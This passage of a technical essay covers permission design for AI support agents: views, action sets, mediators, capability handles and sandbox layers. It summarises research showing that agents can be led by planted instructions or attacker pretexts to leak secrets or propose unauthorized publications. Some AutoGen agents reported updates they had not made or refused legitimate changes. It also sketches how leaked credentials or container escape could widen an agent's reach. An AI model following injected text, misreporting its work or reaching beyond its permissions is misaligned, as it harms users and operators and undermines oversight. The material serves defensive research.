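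Rizvi and colleagues define what each user may see through a set of authorization views. A query is valid, and so accepted, if the database can answer it using only the information in those views. Some queries are valid whatever the tables contain, such as a count of C7's refunded orders. Others are valid only because of what the views currently contain, which the researchers call conditional validity. For example, the agent might ask whether the shop has ever refunded an order. Its view shows that O3 was refunded, so the answer is "yes" whatever the hidden orders contain. If the shop had never refunded C7, the same question would be invalid.

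| The agent's question | True answer | Truman model | Non-Truman model |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many of C7's orders has the shop refunded? | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| How many orders did the shop refund today? | 14 | 0 | rejected |
| Has the shop ever refunded an order? | yes | yes | yes, because the view shows O3 |

Checking validity can take a lot of computation. Conditional validity relies on a comparison between queries, and Zhang and Mendelzon's *Authorization Views and Conditional Query Containment* shows that this comparison is Π₂ᵖ-complete. Computer scientists believe that Π₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones. The result describes the worst case, and real queries may be much easier.

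Most support agents call named tools instead of writing their own queries, so the shop can avoid the general problem. It can offer a tool called "count this customer's refunds", which returns zero for today, and that answer is correct even though the data is filtered. The Truman model gives misleading answers when the filter is narrower than the question. A designer can prevent this by stating the scope in the tool's name and again in its reply, since the model may not take the tool's description into account when it processes the result. If an agent can write free-form queries, the system needs to reject those that reach beyond what the agent may see, or at least state that the answer covers only three orders.

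### What the agent needs in order to decide

The test for a valid query has a close relative for decisions. Let Y(s, a) be 1 if action a is proper in state s and 0 if it isn't. *From Evidence to Effect* calls an observation sufficient if there is some decision rule d that always gets the right answer from it:

d(O(s), a) = Y(s, a) for every state s

Such a rule d exists exactly when Y(s, a) is the same in any two states that produce the same observation for the agent. If d exists, it must give the same answer in both states, so Y must agree on them. Conversely, if Y agrees on every group of states with the same observation, d can return the shared answer for each group.

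Now suppose that two states look alike but require opposite decisions. An agent that approves the action with probability p in one state must approve it with the same probability in the other. It is right with probability p in the first and 1 − p in the second, so if the two states are equally likely, its accuracy is

½p + ½(1 − p) = ½

A more capable model does no better, because p cancels out.

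In the shop, the agent would face this problem if it had only the view and the view left out delivery status. It couldn't tell whether O1 had arrived or was still on a van. But a derived environment also includes the action set, which contains "refund O1" only if O1 has arrived. So for questions that the rules settle, the agent can see what is permitted without seeing why. The pool's balance can stay hidden in the same way, although the agent can infer that at least $40 remains.

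The action set does not help with questions that the rules leave to the agent's judgement. Suppose the shop wants its agents to ask for a photo when a customer has reported several broken items before. If the view omits past claims, the agent cannot tell a first-time claimant from a habitual one, and it may refund both. The designer has to show the agent the claims or a summary such as "four earlier reports of damage", or move the decision into the rule.

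### What happened when researchers hid the deciding fact

*From Evidence to Effect* tests this on agents that decide whether to adopt a new version of a configuration. In one task, the configuration is a policy for removing sensitive data from logs. The current policy removes authorization headers (login details sent with a web request), and a newer candidate also removes cookies. The agent should adopt the candidate if an external publication service accepted it, and keep the current policy if the service rejected it. The task has a version for each case, and the files look identical in both, so the agent can tell them apart only by the service's receipt.

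The researchers combined four tasks, two models (DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini), two directions of change and two sets of facts about authority. This gave 32 cases, which they ran with four kinds of observation:

| What the agent saw | Tasks resolved correctly |
|---|---|
| Git history, with the candidate unavailable | 0 of 32 |
| Git history and both versions | 0 of 32 |
| The same, plus the raw receipts | 32 of 32 |
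| The same facts, arranged in labelled fields | 32 of 32 |

The scoring counted a decision to block as a failure, even when the existing file was already correct, so the zeros do not mean that agents guessed and were always wrong. No agent adopted a version unsafely in any of the four conditions, and in the log task both models chose to block when they lacked the receipt. The one-half result applies to an agent that must choose, whereas these agents could decline. Hiding the receipt therefore reduced the work they completed but did not cause harmful actions. The researchers also built the cases so that the receipt would be decisive, so the contrast demonstrates the theorem more than it measures how often real views omit something essential.

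A sufficient view guarantees only that the right answer can be worked out from it. In a separate study of 96 model calls, the researchers again gave agents the same facts either as raw receipts or in labelled fields. With raw receipts, DeepSeek V4 Flash proposed an unauthorized publication in all eight cases where it lacked permission. With labelled fields it never did so, but it gave an unknown or invalid decision in seven of the eight cases. GPT-5.4 Nano did worse with labelled fields, proposing an unauthorized publication in six of eight cases, compared with one of eight with raw receipts. The samples are small, but they suggest that layout can matter a great deal and that a designer has to test it on the model in use.

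The researchers then passed the 32 saved answers from the labelled-field condition through a mediator, a program that checked authority before publishing. It stopped all six unauthorized proposals and carried out all 12 valid authorized ones. In four other authorized cases, the model had made no valid proposal to carry out. A mediator can block the wrong action when a model misreads its view, but it can't supply the right one.

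### Views that a language model writes

Choosing rows and dropping fields work well for tables but less well for a long document in which one paragraph mixes public advice with secret figures. Some designers use a language model to rewrite such material for each reader.

Bentley and colleagues build their system, Aspective Agentic AI, around this idea. For each audience, a perception agent reads the whole fictional pandemic document and follows a policy to write that audience's aspect. The policy for medical staff, for example, specifies full clinical detail but nothing about border control or the military. Other agents see only an aspect. When one requests a change, an action agent summarises the request and passes it to the perception agent, which checks it against the policy and edits the document if the policy allows.

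In the comparison with AutoGen, where the agents share one chat, the leak rate depended on the attacker's pretext. AutoGen kept the mortality rate secret in 63% of runs when the attacker claimed to be asking on behalf of medical staff, 37% when the attacker claimed the information had been declassified, and 17% when the attacker claimed the policy had changed. AutoGen relied on an instruction to the model to protect the secret, and the attacker could argue against that instruction in the request.

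A second experiment tested updates. Medical staff reported that the incubation period could last ten days instead of seven. The aspective system changed the document, showed the new figure only to the appropriate audiences, and refused the same request from the public. In AutoGen, some agents refused the legitimate change or reported an update they had not made, and one included the new figure in the public's version.

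The aspective system leaked nothing in 30 runs, but that result is statistically compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 10%. The sample texts also contain errors that a leak test would not find. The original predicts that 85% of the world's population will die, whereas the version for medical staff predicts that 85% "could be affected." The original also describes a disease that resists every current vaccine, but the public version reassures readers about vaccination, as its policy requires. An agent that answers questions from the public version would unknowingly mislead people, much as in the Truman model.

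If the secret is a known value, ordinary code can remove it before the model starts writing, but the model may still distort the rest.

### A model that chooses what to share

*LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) presents AgentSandbox, a framework in which a language model chooses which facts to release. The setting is a personal assistant that stores its user's preferences, contact details and card numbers. A persistent agent keeps this profile and never deals with outside services. For each task, it starts an ephemeral agent, which talks to those services and shuts down when the task is done. A component called the data minimiser sits between the two agents and decides what the ephemeral agent may see.

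Suppose the user asks for a five-day trip to Paris. The ephemeral agent needs dates and travel preferences but not a social security number, so it isn't given the number and can't reveal it to a compromised hotel service. If sharing some data would fall outside the policy, the framework can ask the user for a justification. A filter also checks what the ephemeral agent sends back, so that hostile instructions from the hotel don't reach the stored profile.

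The data minimiser is a prompted model that reads the request, judges its risk and returns a structured policy. The policy lists the permitted tools, limits on their arguments, trusted web domains and the minimum data needed from the user's profile. Another component repeatedly proposes new versions of the prompts, observes how well tasks go with each version and keeps the best. The user doesn't have to write rules, but nobody can tell in advance what the minimiser will release.

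Zhang and colleagues tested the whole framework on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks such as banking and travel booking, with malicious instructions planted in tool results. With GPT-4o, the framework reduced the average attack success rate across the four areas from 44.35% to 4.34%. The 44.35% is the average of the attack columns in the paper's results. The paper's text instead gives 58.84%, which is the undefended agent's average rate of task completion under attack. Without an attack, the protected agent completed 82.00% of tasks, compared with 83.81% for the undefended agent. With a simpler defence, which asked the model to select the tools it needed before starting, 8.90% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 71.24% of tasks.

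These results provide little evidence about hiding data, because AgentDojo mostly measures whether the agent carries out a malicious action, and the main comparison uses only one style of attack. The paper reports no separate result for the minimiser. In the one successful defence it prints in full, the agent reads the planted instruction and tries to send money, and an action set blocks the call. The case for the minimiser rests mainly on the simpler argument that an agent can't disclose data it doesn't have.

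AgentSandbox also assumes that the user's request is benign, which a support desk can't assume about its customers. If a minimiser read C7's message to decide which orders were relevant, C7 could use it to ask for a wider view. The rule that starts from the ticket does not depend on what C7 writes.

### Keeping hostile text away from the model that decides

The view can also protect the agent from prompt injections, which C7's messages, web pages and courier notes may all carry even when the record of their contents is accurate.

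One remedy is the Dual LLM pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. A privileged model plans, and a quarantined model reads untrusted text. The privileged model refers to that text only through handles. CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) builds on this pattern. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL adds rules on the use of data, which a program enforces, and asks the user to confirm some steps. A hostile web page can then affect the content of a value, but its text can't reach the privileged model directly.

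This kind of separation can greatly reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. Jiang and colleagues cite AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks change as they proceed, on which the tested versions of CaMeL completed no tasks. A planner that cannot read its results will struggle when the next step depends on them, and an automated test has no user to confirm anything. Either could explain the result. The first is another case of insufficient observation, here a side effect of keeping out attacks.

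PerMIT applies the same separation to an agent's long-term memory. The system treats as trusted only what the user types and what someone has confirmed at a gate. Every tool result enters memory as untrusted. A quarantined reader with no tools searches this material for the planner, which receives a handle instead of the text. If the planner needs to read the text or pass it to a tool, the gate displays the exact content, its source and its intended use for approval. Once it is approved, the system makes a trusted copy and leaves the untrusted original in place.

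The paper follows one case through two sessions. In the first, the user types a dentist's name and phone number, and the agent searches the web for the dentist. One result contains a planted instruction to forward the user's files to a stranger. The planner receives only confirmation that the search took place, and the page goes into memory as untrusted. In the second session, the user asks the agent to email the dentist's number to their sister. The reader searches memory, and the planner puts the resulting handle into the body of the email without access to the text it stands for. If the reader has picked the planted instruction by mistake, the gate shows that text to the reviewer, who can reject it. If it has picked the phone number, the reviewer approves and the email goes out.

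The handles themselves must reveal nothing, or an attacker could send signals to the planner by adding or removing items in memory. PerMIT therefore numbers handles by the order of the planner's requests, and a search returns the same handle whether or not it finds anything.

### What PerMIT's theorems prove

Jiang and colleagues prove two theorems about this interface. One of them, Action Integrity, states that every argument to a sensitive tool is either a value the user typed or one the user approved, byte for byte, for that tool. They prove it by induction over the system's steps. No step that brings in outside text grants that text any authority, and every route to a sensitive tool requires typed text or an approval.

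Reasoning Integrity compares two runs of the agent. Let DT(ρ) be the complete record of what the gate displayed and what the reviewer decided in run ρ, and let Beh(ρ) be the planner's operations, tool calls and replies. Then

DT(ρ₁) = DT(ρ₂) ⟹ Beh(ρ₁) = Beh(ρ₂)

If the gate's record is the same across runs, the planner behaves the same, even when the untrusted content is completely different. Hidden text can therefore influence the planner only by changing something on that record, so an auditor who wants to know how an attack got through only has to examine the record.

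Both theorems assume that the software labels every item by its true source, that stored items never change and that the gate displays them faithfully. Action Integrity also assumes that an approval reflects what the user really wants. If a language model or a hurried person approves a malicious value, that value counts as authorized. Reasoning Integrity doesn't need correct approvals, but the two runs it compares must begin from matching states and have the same typed input, timing of events and random choices. Neither theorem covers a compromised version of the trusted software or information that leaks through response times.

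An approval ties a value to a tool, but not to a task, a date or the call's other arguments. Once the user has approved the dentist's number for email, the agent can send it to any other address that the user has typed or approved. Two harmless approvals can therefore allow a message that nobody reviewed as a whole. A mediator that checks the complete action, as in the shop, would prevent this.

Lean 4, a program that checks mathematical proofs, has verified both theorems for a single user and for runs of any length. It has not checked the full treatment of batched requests or any of the results about sharing memory between users, which have only written proofs. As with Sterling's proofs, the software in use may not match the formal model.

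### What PerMIT costs

Jiang and colleagues tested PerMIT on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark in which hostile text lies dormant in an agent's memory until a later session. Against agents with no defence, attacks succeeded up to 80% of the time, with the highest rate on Kimi-K2.5 with two common kinds of memory. With PerMIT and a language model deciding what to approve at the gate, none of the recorded attacks succeeded on any of the four main models. But attacks succeeded only 0% to 10% of the time even when the gate approved everything, so the language model had few chances to fail. The researchers leave open how well it would resist an attacker who kept adjusting the text to get it approved.

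The reviewers' mistakes on harmless content are easier to see. Each of the four models wrongly rejected between 8.6% and 14% of its own requests when it reviewed them. A small model, Qwen-3.5-4B, rejected 32.2% of Kimi's. This lowered Kimi's score for useful memory to 50, from 90 when every decision was correct. The score averages seven abilities, and one weak ability lowers it more than it would lower a simple average.

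PerMIT also lets users share approved items. Once an item has enough separate approvals, everyone can read it without another review. In one trial, 90 agents built a shared store of advice about fixing phone problems. New agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.65 on later tasks without the store, 0.80 with the 48 approved items and 0.88 with all 71 items. Agents running the other two models also scored highest with all the items, though by only 0.01 for Kimi. The researchers built each store once and did not test these differences for significance, but the pattern is consistent with the filter removing useful material when nobody is attacking. The filter also kept out a separate set of 12 planted items, none of which gained enough approvals.

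The shop can't copy PerMIT's trust rule directly. PerMIT treats typed text as trusted because its user is also the person it protects, but the shop has to be suspicious of the messages C7 types. Asking an employee to approve every complaint before the agent reads it would remove much of the benefit of having an agent.

A narrower channel would suit the shop better. A quarantined reader could turn each complaint into a form that names one of the customer's three orders and one of four problems (broken, late, missing or other). Trusted code would reject anything else. The deciding model would then receive C7's complaint as one of only 12 possible combinations, none of which can carry an instruction. A hostile message could still make the reader fill in the form wrongly, but the worst result would be an undeserved refund of O1, the only refund in the action set. A complaint about any problem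 not listed would arrive as "other", and the agent would have to pass it to a person who can read what C7 wrote.

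## Computing which actions the agent may attempt

The view tells the support agent that O1 has arrived and cost $40. The action set, A_i(s), determines what the agent can do about it. To compute the set, the trusted program needs a contract for each tool. The contract lists the tool's preconditions (what must be true before a call), its effects (what the call changes) and its risk (how much harm a mistaken call could do). The shop's contract for refunds might look like this:

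```
refund(order o, amount m)
  preconditions:  customer(o) = customer(ticket(i))
                  status(o) = delivered
                  price(o) ≤ pool
                  0 < m ≤ price(o)
  effects:        status(o) becomes refunded
                  pool falls by m
  risk:           high
```

The action set then contains every call whose preconditions hold now:

A_i(s) = {(t, x) : pre_t(i, x, s) is true}

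Here t is a tool and x is a choice of arguments for it. All three orders belong to C7, so the status and the price decide which of them the agent can refund:

| Order | Delivered and not refunded? | Price within the pool's $60? | Offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| O1 | yes | yes, $40 | refund up to $40 |
| O2 | no, in transit | no, $120 | nothing |
| O3 | no, already refunded | yes, $25 | nothing |

The other contracts let the agent read any order that belongs to the ticket's customer, message that customer, and close the ticket while it is open. Together with "refund O1 up to $40", this gives the six actions at version 17.

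The single entry "Refund O1 up to $40" also covers partial refunds, such as $15 for a scratch. O2 fails two conditions, so it would become refundable only if it arrived and Finance added at least $60 to the pool. If the designer had instead capped refunds at the smaller of the price and the pool, O2 would qualify for up to $60 on arrival, and that limit would reveal the pool's balance.

### Showing only the next useful tool

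Six actions make a short menu, but an office assistant may have a hundred tools, many of them callable at any moment. Babu and Iyer (2026), in *ToolChoiceConfusion*, argue that such an agent should see only the tool it needs next. Their method, causal minimal tool filtering, borrows preconditions and effects from STRIPS, a planning program from 1971. The state s_t is the set of facts available at step t. Each tool i requires the facts R_i and produces the facts E_i, and the task is complete when the state contains every fact in the goal g. The agent can call a tool when R_i ⊆ s_t, and the call produces a new state:

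s_{t+1} = s_t ∪ E_i

Before each step, the filter searches for the shortest sequence of tool calls that leads from the current state to the goal. It shows the agent only the first tool in that sequence.

Suppose a user asks an agent to move tomorrow's dentist appointment to 4 PM. The agent doesn't have the event ID that the update tool requires, but the search tool can provide it. The shortest sequence is to search and then update, so the agent sees only the search tool at first and only the update tool afterwards. It never sees the tools for creating and deleting events, although a keyword filter might well include them.

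Babu and Iyer tested the filter on 102 tasks involving calendars, email and files. They used 100 simulated tools that returned scripted results, and four models from the Nova and Claude families. Agents that saw every tool completed 83% of the tasks and averaged 24,569 tokens per task. With the filter, they completed 99% and averaged 2,405 tokens. Claude 3.5 Haiku gained the most, rising from 48% to 94%, while Claude Sonnet 4 completed every task with or without the filter.

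*ToolMenuBench*, by the same two researchers, tests the same filter in 26,460 runs on seven models, again with simulated tools. The researchers varied the number of tools (25, 100 or 250) and added decoys such as near-duplicates of the right tool. In the main test, agents completed 32.1% of tasks with the full list of tools and 85.7% with the filter.

The filter's success is weak evidence of how well models choose tools, because a model shown a single tool just has to call it properly. The results mostly show that the filter can find its designers' intended solutions using contracts they also wrote. Even with the filter, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed only 62.2% of the main *ToolMenuBench* tasks, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 completed them all. The paper mentions tool-call formatting and refusals as possible reasons for differences between models.

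In both studies, agents did worse with a menu of every callable tool than with the full list (65% against 83%, and 24.0% against 32.1%). This menu is the closest of those tested to the shop's action set. Callable tools that are useless for the task don't explain the gap, because the full list contains them too. In the first study, the simulation apparently returned scripted results without checking preconditions, so agents with the full list may have been able to skip steps. *ToolMenuBench* did check preconditions, so its gap needs another explanation. Removing forbidden actions therefore may not make an agent better at its work.

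Causal filtering also fits the shop poorly. It needs a goal, and if the program set "O1 refunded" as the goal, it would have decided C7's complaint before the agent read it. And because s_t only gains facts, it can't represent that a refund lowers the pool or that the agent can refund O1 only once. The shop could use such a filter to suggest the next step, but the action set would still have to determine what the agent may do.

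### Requiring authorization for risky tools

A useful tool can also be dangerous. If the shortest way to finish a task is to delete a file, causal filtering offers the delete tool as soon as the agent can call it. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, add a condition for tools with medium or high risk. Each has a set of authorization variables, α_i, which are facts that must be in the state before the agent sees the tool:

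show tool i only if it is the next step and (its risk is low or α_i ⊆ s_t)

In risk-aware causal gating, for example, the tool for transferring money requires the fact "payment confirmed", which a separate confirmation tool supplies. When an authorization is missing, the method offers the lowest-risk tool that can obtain it. If no trusted tool can, the method offers no risky action and asks for outside help.

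The method also makes risky routes more expensive in the search. The score of a sequence π is

score(π) = Σ c_i + λ Σ risk(ρ_i)

where c_i is the cost of each call (1 in the experiments), ρ_i is its risk level, and low, medium and high risk count as 0, 1 and 4. The operator chooses λ. At the default of 2, one high-risk call costs 1 + 2 × 4 = 9, as much as nine low-risk calls. At 0.5 it costs only 3, and the search kept choosing dangerous shortcuts that the authorization rule then blocked. Agents completed 89% of tasks at that setting and all of them at the default.

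Iyer and Babu wrote their own benchmark, RiskGate, which adds 80 tasks to the earlier 102. In the new tasks, a high-risk tool looks attractive before the agent has authorization to use it. The researchers planted three versions of a malicious instruction in each, giving 240 attacks, and first ran a scripted agent that obeys a planted instruction whenever it can see the necessary tool. RiskGate's tools are also simulated. The results of all three studies can be set side by side:

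| What the agent saw | Tasks completed, Babu and Iyer | Tasks completed, *ToolMenuBench* | Attacks that succeeded, Iyer and Babu |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tools | 83% | 32.1% | 100% |
| Ten best keyword matches | 72% | 22.4% | 100% |
| Every callable tool | 65% | 24.0% | 75% |
| Next tool on the shortest path | 99% | 85.7% | 25% |
| Next tool, if authorized | not tested | not tested | 0% |

Seven language models then replaced the scripted agent for the last two conditions, and all had the same results, 25% and 0%. The 25% is the share of the new tasks (20 of 80) that the researchers wrote with a dangerous shortcut. The software also forced models to choose a tool wherever it could, so the test doesn't measure how well they resist malicious instructions, but it does show that the rule works as designed and didn't block the tasks that needed a risky tool.

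The guarantee depends on where the authorization comes from. When the researchers let planted text set the authorization variables, the attack success rate rose from 0% back to 25%. Iyer and Babu therefore let only trusted steps, such as a user's confirmation, set these variables. This rule can still be too loose, because in RiskGate the tool that reads an email also supplies the approval to delete it. The paper says such facts come from verified metadata or explicit user action, but a designer would have to confirm that for each tool. In the shop, a manager's recorded approval of an unusual refund could serve as an authorization variable.

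The same two people designed the methods and the benchmarks in all three studies, and none of the studies used real services. Iyer and Babu call the lack of an independent adversarial benchmark the most important gap in their evidence.

### Leaving an action out or refusing it

The shop can prevent a refund of O2 by leaving the action off the agent's menu or by listing it and refusing the call. Leaving it out shortens the prompt, and if C7 insists on a refund and persuades the agent, the agent still cannot choose that action.

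But the agent can't tell why an action is missing. Suppose another agent's refund reduces the pool to $30 and "refund O1" disappears from the menu. The agent now sees a delivered, broken item that it can't refund, and it may tell C7 that the order doesn't qualify. This resembles the false answers of the Truman model. A refusal with the message "the refund pool is too low, ask a supervisor" would let the agent give C7 an accurate answer and pass the case on. Refusals also appear in the log, so the shop's staff can see when agents repeatedly need an action they can't take.

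A refusal wastes one of the agent's turns, and the agent may try again. The stated reason may also reveal information that the agent's view was meant to hide. For common cases, the shop can instead leave the action out and put a short explanation in the view, such as "O2: refundable after delivery, subject to funds."

### Hiding tools and checking calls

*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) combines the two approaches for free-form requests, where no ticket records what the agent is supposed to do. A program turns each user request into a short-lived certificate that states which kinds of action the request justifies, which records those actions may touch, and any limits on their effects. The program may use fixed rules or a language model, but it takes the request only from the user's message, never from attachments or tool results.

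The agent sees only tools that both the certificate and the organisation's standing policy allow, so a faulty certificate can't grant anything the policy forbids. The gateway, which acts as the mediator, also compares each proposed call and its arguments with the certificate. If the user asks for a new entry with an amount of 23.50, the gateway refuses a call for 2,350, even though the agent can see the tool for creating entries. Each refusal includes a code. One code means the request was unclear and the user should clarify it. Another means the call exceeded a limit, so repeating it unchanged won't help.

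Zhu and Wang compared these controls on 12 simulated tasks, seven of which involved an attack or an ambiguous request:

| Controls | Unsafe actions carried out | Unjustified high-risk tools shown, all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | 7 of 7 | 33 |
| Hiding tools | 2 of 7 | 0 |
| Checking calls | 0 of 7 | 33 |
| Hiding tools and checking calls | 0 of 7 | 0 |

In a small test of the rules with scripted behaviour, hiding tools didn't stop agents from calling a permitted tool with excessive arguments, but checking calls did. A trial with three open-weight models on 54 attack tasks had similar results. Hiding tools lowered the rate of unsafe proposals from 50–93%, depending on the model, to 44–70%, and the check on calls then rejected all the remaining unsafe proposals.

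A hidden tool still needs this check. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, has separate requests for listing tools and for calling them (Acharya and Gupta, 2026, *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents*). Removing a tool from the list doesn't stop the server from accepting calls to it, and a model may still call a tool whose name appeared earlier in the conversation. Iyer and Babu's guarantee also depends on the software rejecting any call to a tool that isn't on the current menu. An agent that can run shell commands may not need the tool at all.

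The certificate is the weak part of Zhu and Wang's design. Language models identified the right kind of action in 73% to 85% of requests but the exact limits on records in only 18% to 58%. With model-written certificates, the full system accepted 40 unsafe proposals in 198 trials with attacks or ambiguous requests. All 40 became drafts for a person to review, and none took effect. In 108 trials with legitimate requests, the system completed none without review, 36 became drafts, and 67 failed because the model wrote a malformed call. Applying stricter limits to the saved results would have eliminated the unsafe drafts but also cut the legitimate ones from 36 to 15.

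The data was synthetic, and Zhu and Wang wrote the tasks and the correct certificates. They also helped design OpenPort, the gateway that turns risky calls into drafts. They didn't run the models with OpenPort alone, so it's unclear how much the certificates contributed to the absence of unsafe effects. The models often missed exact limits, a problem the shop avoids because its records already contain the order and the $40.

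### Handles in place of order numbers

Suppose the refund tool accepts an order number as text and runs with the shop's authority over all 10,000 orders. C7 writes a message that mentions order O5120, which belongs to someone else, and the agent passes that number to the tool. C7 has no right to a refund on O5120, but the tool has the authority to issue one, so it will do so unless something checks who owns the order.

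In 1988, the programmer Norm Hardy named this kind of failure the confused deputy. His deputy was a compiler with permission to write files in a system directory. A user who could not directly overwrite the billing file in that directory asked the compiler to save some output under that file's name, and the compiler overwrote it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) explains that the deputy confuses its authority to act with the caller's choice of what to act on. Any agent that acts for someone else can make the same mistake.

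Capabilities, the unforgeable tickets in Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary, prevent this by joining the name to the permission. Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn introduced the idea in 1966, in a paper on computers that run several programs at once. For the agent on C7's ticket, the mediator could keep this table:

| Handle | Refers to | Permits |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | O1 | read, refund up to $40 |
| h2 | O2 | read |
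| h3 | O3 | read |

The agent can still see order numbers, which it needs when it writes to C7, but its tools accept only handles. To refund O1, it calls "refund h1, $40." No handle refers to O5120, so the agent cannot request that refund, whatever C7 writes. Guessing "h4" also fails, because the mediator looks up each handle in the agent's table and finds no entry for h4. A call to refund h2 fails because h2 permits only reading.

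A check on the order's owner would also stop the refund of O5120, provided that every tool performs the check. If a developer adds a tool for changing delivery addresses but forgets the check, and the tool accepts order numbers, the agent can redirect anyone's parcel. Accepting only handles would limit the mistake to C7's three orders. However, handles don't help the agent choose correctly among those three, and the mediator has to update the table as the state changes.

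An agent can also derive a weaker capability from one it holds and pass it on, but it can never derive a stronger one. If the support agent asks a second agent to draft a reply about O1, it can pass on a read-only version of h1. An attacker who misleads the second agent then can't use that agent to get a refund.

Capabilities don't control what an agent says through a channel it is allowed to use. *DelegateGuard* (2026), a design for agents that delegate work, proves that a monitor can't prevent leaks to a destination that is both authorized and visible from outside if it checks only capabilities and ignores the content and quantity of data. C7's inbox is such a destination. The agent may write to it and could include anything it knows, so the shop must either check the messages or keep secrets out of the agent's view.

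### When nobody can list the actions in advance

The shop has only four types of action, but many people want agents for work that they can't plan in detail. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) states the objection: "An agent will attempt things nobody anticipated." A model chooses its tools and composes their arguments while it runs, so nobody can write out every possible action beforehand.

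A rule can define a set of actions without listing each one. "Refund O1 up to $40" covers 4,000 amounts in whole cents, and the program applies the rule to each amount when it arises. New types of action are harder, because the program has no rule for them. Oswal and Cadeddu let each organisation define its own types and add more as agents reveal what is missing. The system refuses any undefined type, records the attempt and shows it to an operator, who can then write a definition.

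Suppose C7 wants a replacement for O1 instead of a refund, and the agent tries to call "exchange." The mediator refuses and records the attempt. If this happens often, the shop can write a contract for exchanges that requires, for example, a delivered order and an item in stock. As with the shop's other rules, the log should record which version of the contract applied.

Oswal and Cadeddu also explain how to record these attempts safely. Agents tend to repeat failed calls, and one stuck in a loop could fill the table, so the system keeps only one row for each type of action in an organisation. The row contains the names of the arguments but not their values, since nobody has yet decided which values are sensitive. If the recording fails, the action is still refused.

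The drawback of this reply is that the first attempt at any new type of action always fails, and someone then has to write a rule. The reply also works better for specific actions than for general ones. An operator could define "run a command" as a type, but the definition would cover almost anything the computer can do. Frequent attempts don't prove that an action is worth adding, since attackers can prompt agents to make them. Oswal and Cadeddu work for Aurite AI, which built the system. They have it running in a few private pilots and report no measured outcomes. They say simpler checks inside the agent's own program are enough when the actions are few and fixed, everything runs within one trusted organisation, and no outsider will need proof of what happened. The shop meets the first condition but may not meet the last, since a customer or card company may dispute a refund.

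Leaving actions off the menu weakens this way of learning. An agent that sees only six actions may never try to exchange O1. It may apologise to C7 and close the ticket, leaving no sign in the log that anyone wanted an exchange. The shop could add a seventh action, "request something not listed", which changes no orders and moves no money but records what the agent would have done.

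## Matching the computed environment to what the agent can really reach

The six actions in the action set for C7's ticket cover what the agent can do only if it has no other way to act. Suppose the shop adds a tool that runs short Python programs, so that the agent can read attachments and work out partial refunds. This adds one harmless-looking action to the set, but what the programs can do depends on the files, passwords and network connections of the machine that runs them, and none of these appear in the trusted state.

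### The requirement

An agent's reach is every effect it can bring about through any chain of tools, programs and services. To compute it, start with the set X_0 of tools that the agent can call, and keep adding whatever the members of the set give access to:

X_{n+1} = X_n ∪ {y : some x in X_n gives access to y}

Once a round adds nothing new, the set is the closure, X*. The agent's reach consists of all the effects that members of X* can cause, and it has to lie inside the permitted effects:

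reach_i ⊆ P_i(s)

P_i(s) contains the effects of the actions in A_i(s), plus any side effects the shop allows, such as writing temporary files. Reading counts as an effect, so the requirement also covers reading anything outside the agent's view.

Suppose someone once set up a nightly sales report on the machine that runs the Python tool, and left the password for the order database in its settings. The password belongs to an account that can edit orders as well as read them. The closure then grows like this:

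| Round | Newly available | Effects gained |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | the mediator and the Python tool | the six actions, and calculations |
| 1 | the machine's files, settings and network connection | reading the password |
| 2 | the order database | reading and editing all 10,000 orders |

The rule and the mediator both work correctly here, yet the agent can read the 9,997 orders that its view leaves out and write to the trusted state. If it changed O3 from refunded to delivered, the mediator would accept a second $25 refund, because every precondition would hold.

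The mediator has the authority to issue any refund, so a simple closure would count every refund as within the agent's reach. The shop should instead count only the requests that the mediator accepts, which is safe as long as its checks are correct and the agent can't alter the mediator.

Nobody can determine what the Python tool can reach by examining its programs, because the agent writes new ones as it runs. The shop can instead assume the worst case, that a program will do everything the machine allows. A sandbox reduces that worst case by restricting what the machine allows.

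### What each sandbox layer can express

Namespaces are a Linux feature that gives a group of programs its own list of files, running processes and network connections. A program can't open a file that isn't on its list, much as the agent can't look up an order that isn't in its view. The shop could give the Python tool a folder with the attachments from C7's ticket and leave out the sales report's settings.

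A system-call filter checks the requests that programs make to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Linux's standard filter, seccomp, checks a call's type and numeric arguments, so it can block all new network connections but can't distinguish between two file names. Two other Linux tools, AppArmor and Landlock, can restrict particular files. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that all three control which resources a program can access, not what it does with them. The tools also need a policy written in advance, and their errors don't explain which rule the agent broke.

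A container is the usual way to combine these two layers. Programs in a container share the host machine's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel can defeat both layers. A virtual machine gives programs their own kernel on simulated hardware, and an intruder who takes over that kernel still has to break out of the virtual machine. In March 2026, researchers at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute published a benchmark that tests whether models can escape from containers, and stronger models have appeared since.

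A default-deny network blocks every outgoing connection except those on a short list. Permitted traffic goes through a proxy, a trusted program that forwards requests. Since most traffic is encrypted, the proxy can normally read a request's destination but not its content. The shop could let the proxy decrypt and check requests, but then the proxy would be doing the mediator's job.

The last layer keeps credentials outside the sandbox, much as Bhadane and colleagues give them only to a connector. The mediator or proxy adds the credential after approving a request, so the agent's program never has one to copy or misuse.

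| Layer | A rule it can express for the shop | A rule it can't express |
|---|---|---|
| File and process namespaces | open only the attachments on C7's ticket | show three rows of a shared order file |
| System-call filter | open no new network connections | allow a $40 refund but not a $60 one |
| Virtual machine | run on a separate kernel | anything about orders or customers |
| Default-deny network | connect only to the mediator | refund O1 but not O3 |
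| Credentials held outside | only the mediator can log in to the refund service | refund only delivered orders |

The rules in the right-hand column are all about the task, and the sandbox doesn't need to express them if the only way out of it leads to the mediator. The sandbox blocks every other path, and the mediator decides which requests to let through. The sandbox can therefore stay the same when order O1 is refunded and the action set shrinks from six actions to five.

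### Removing tools by name

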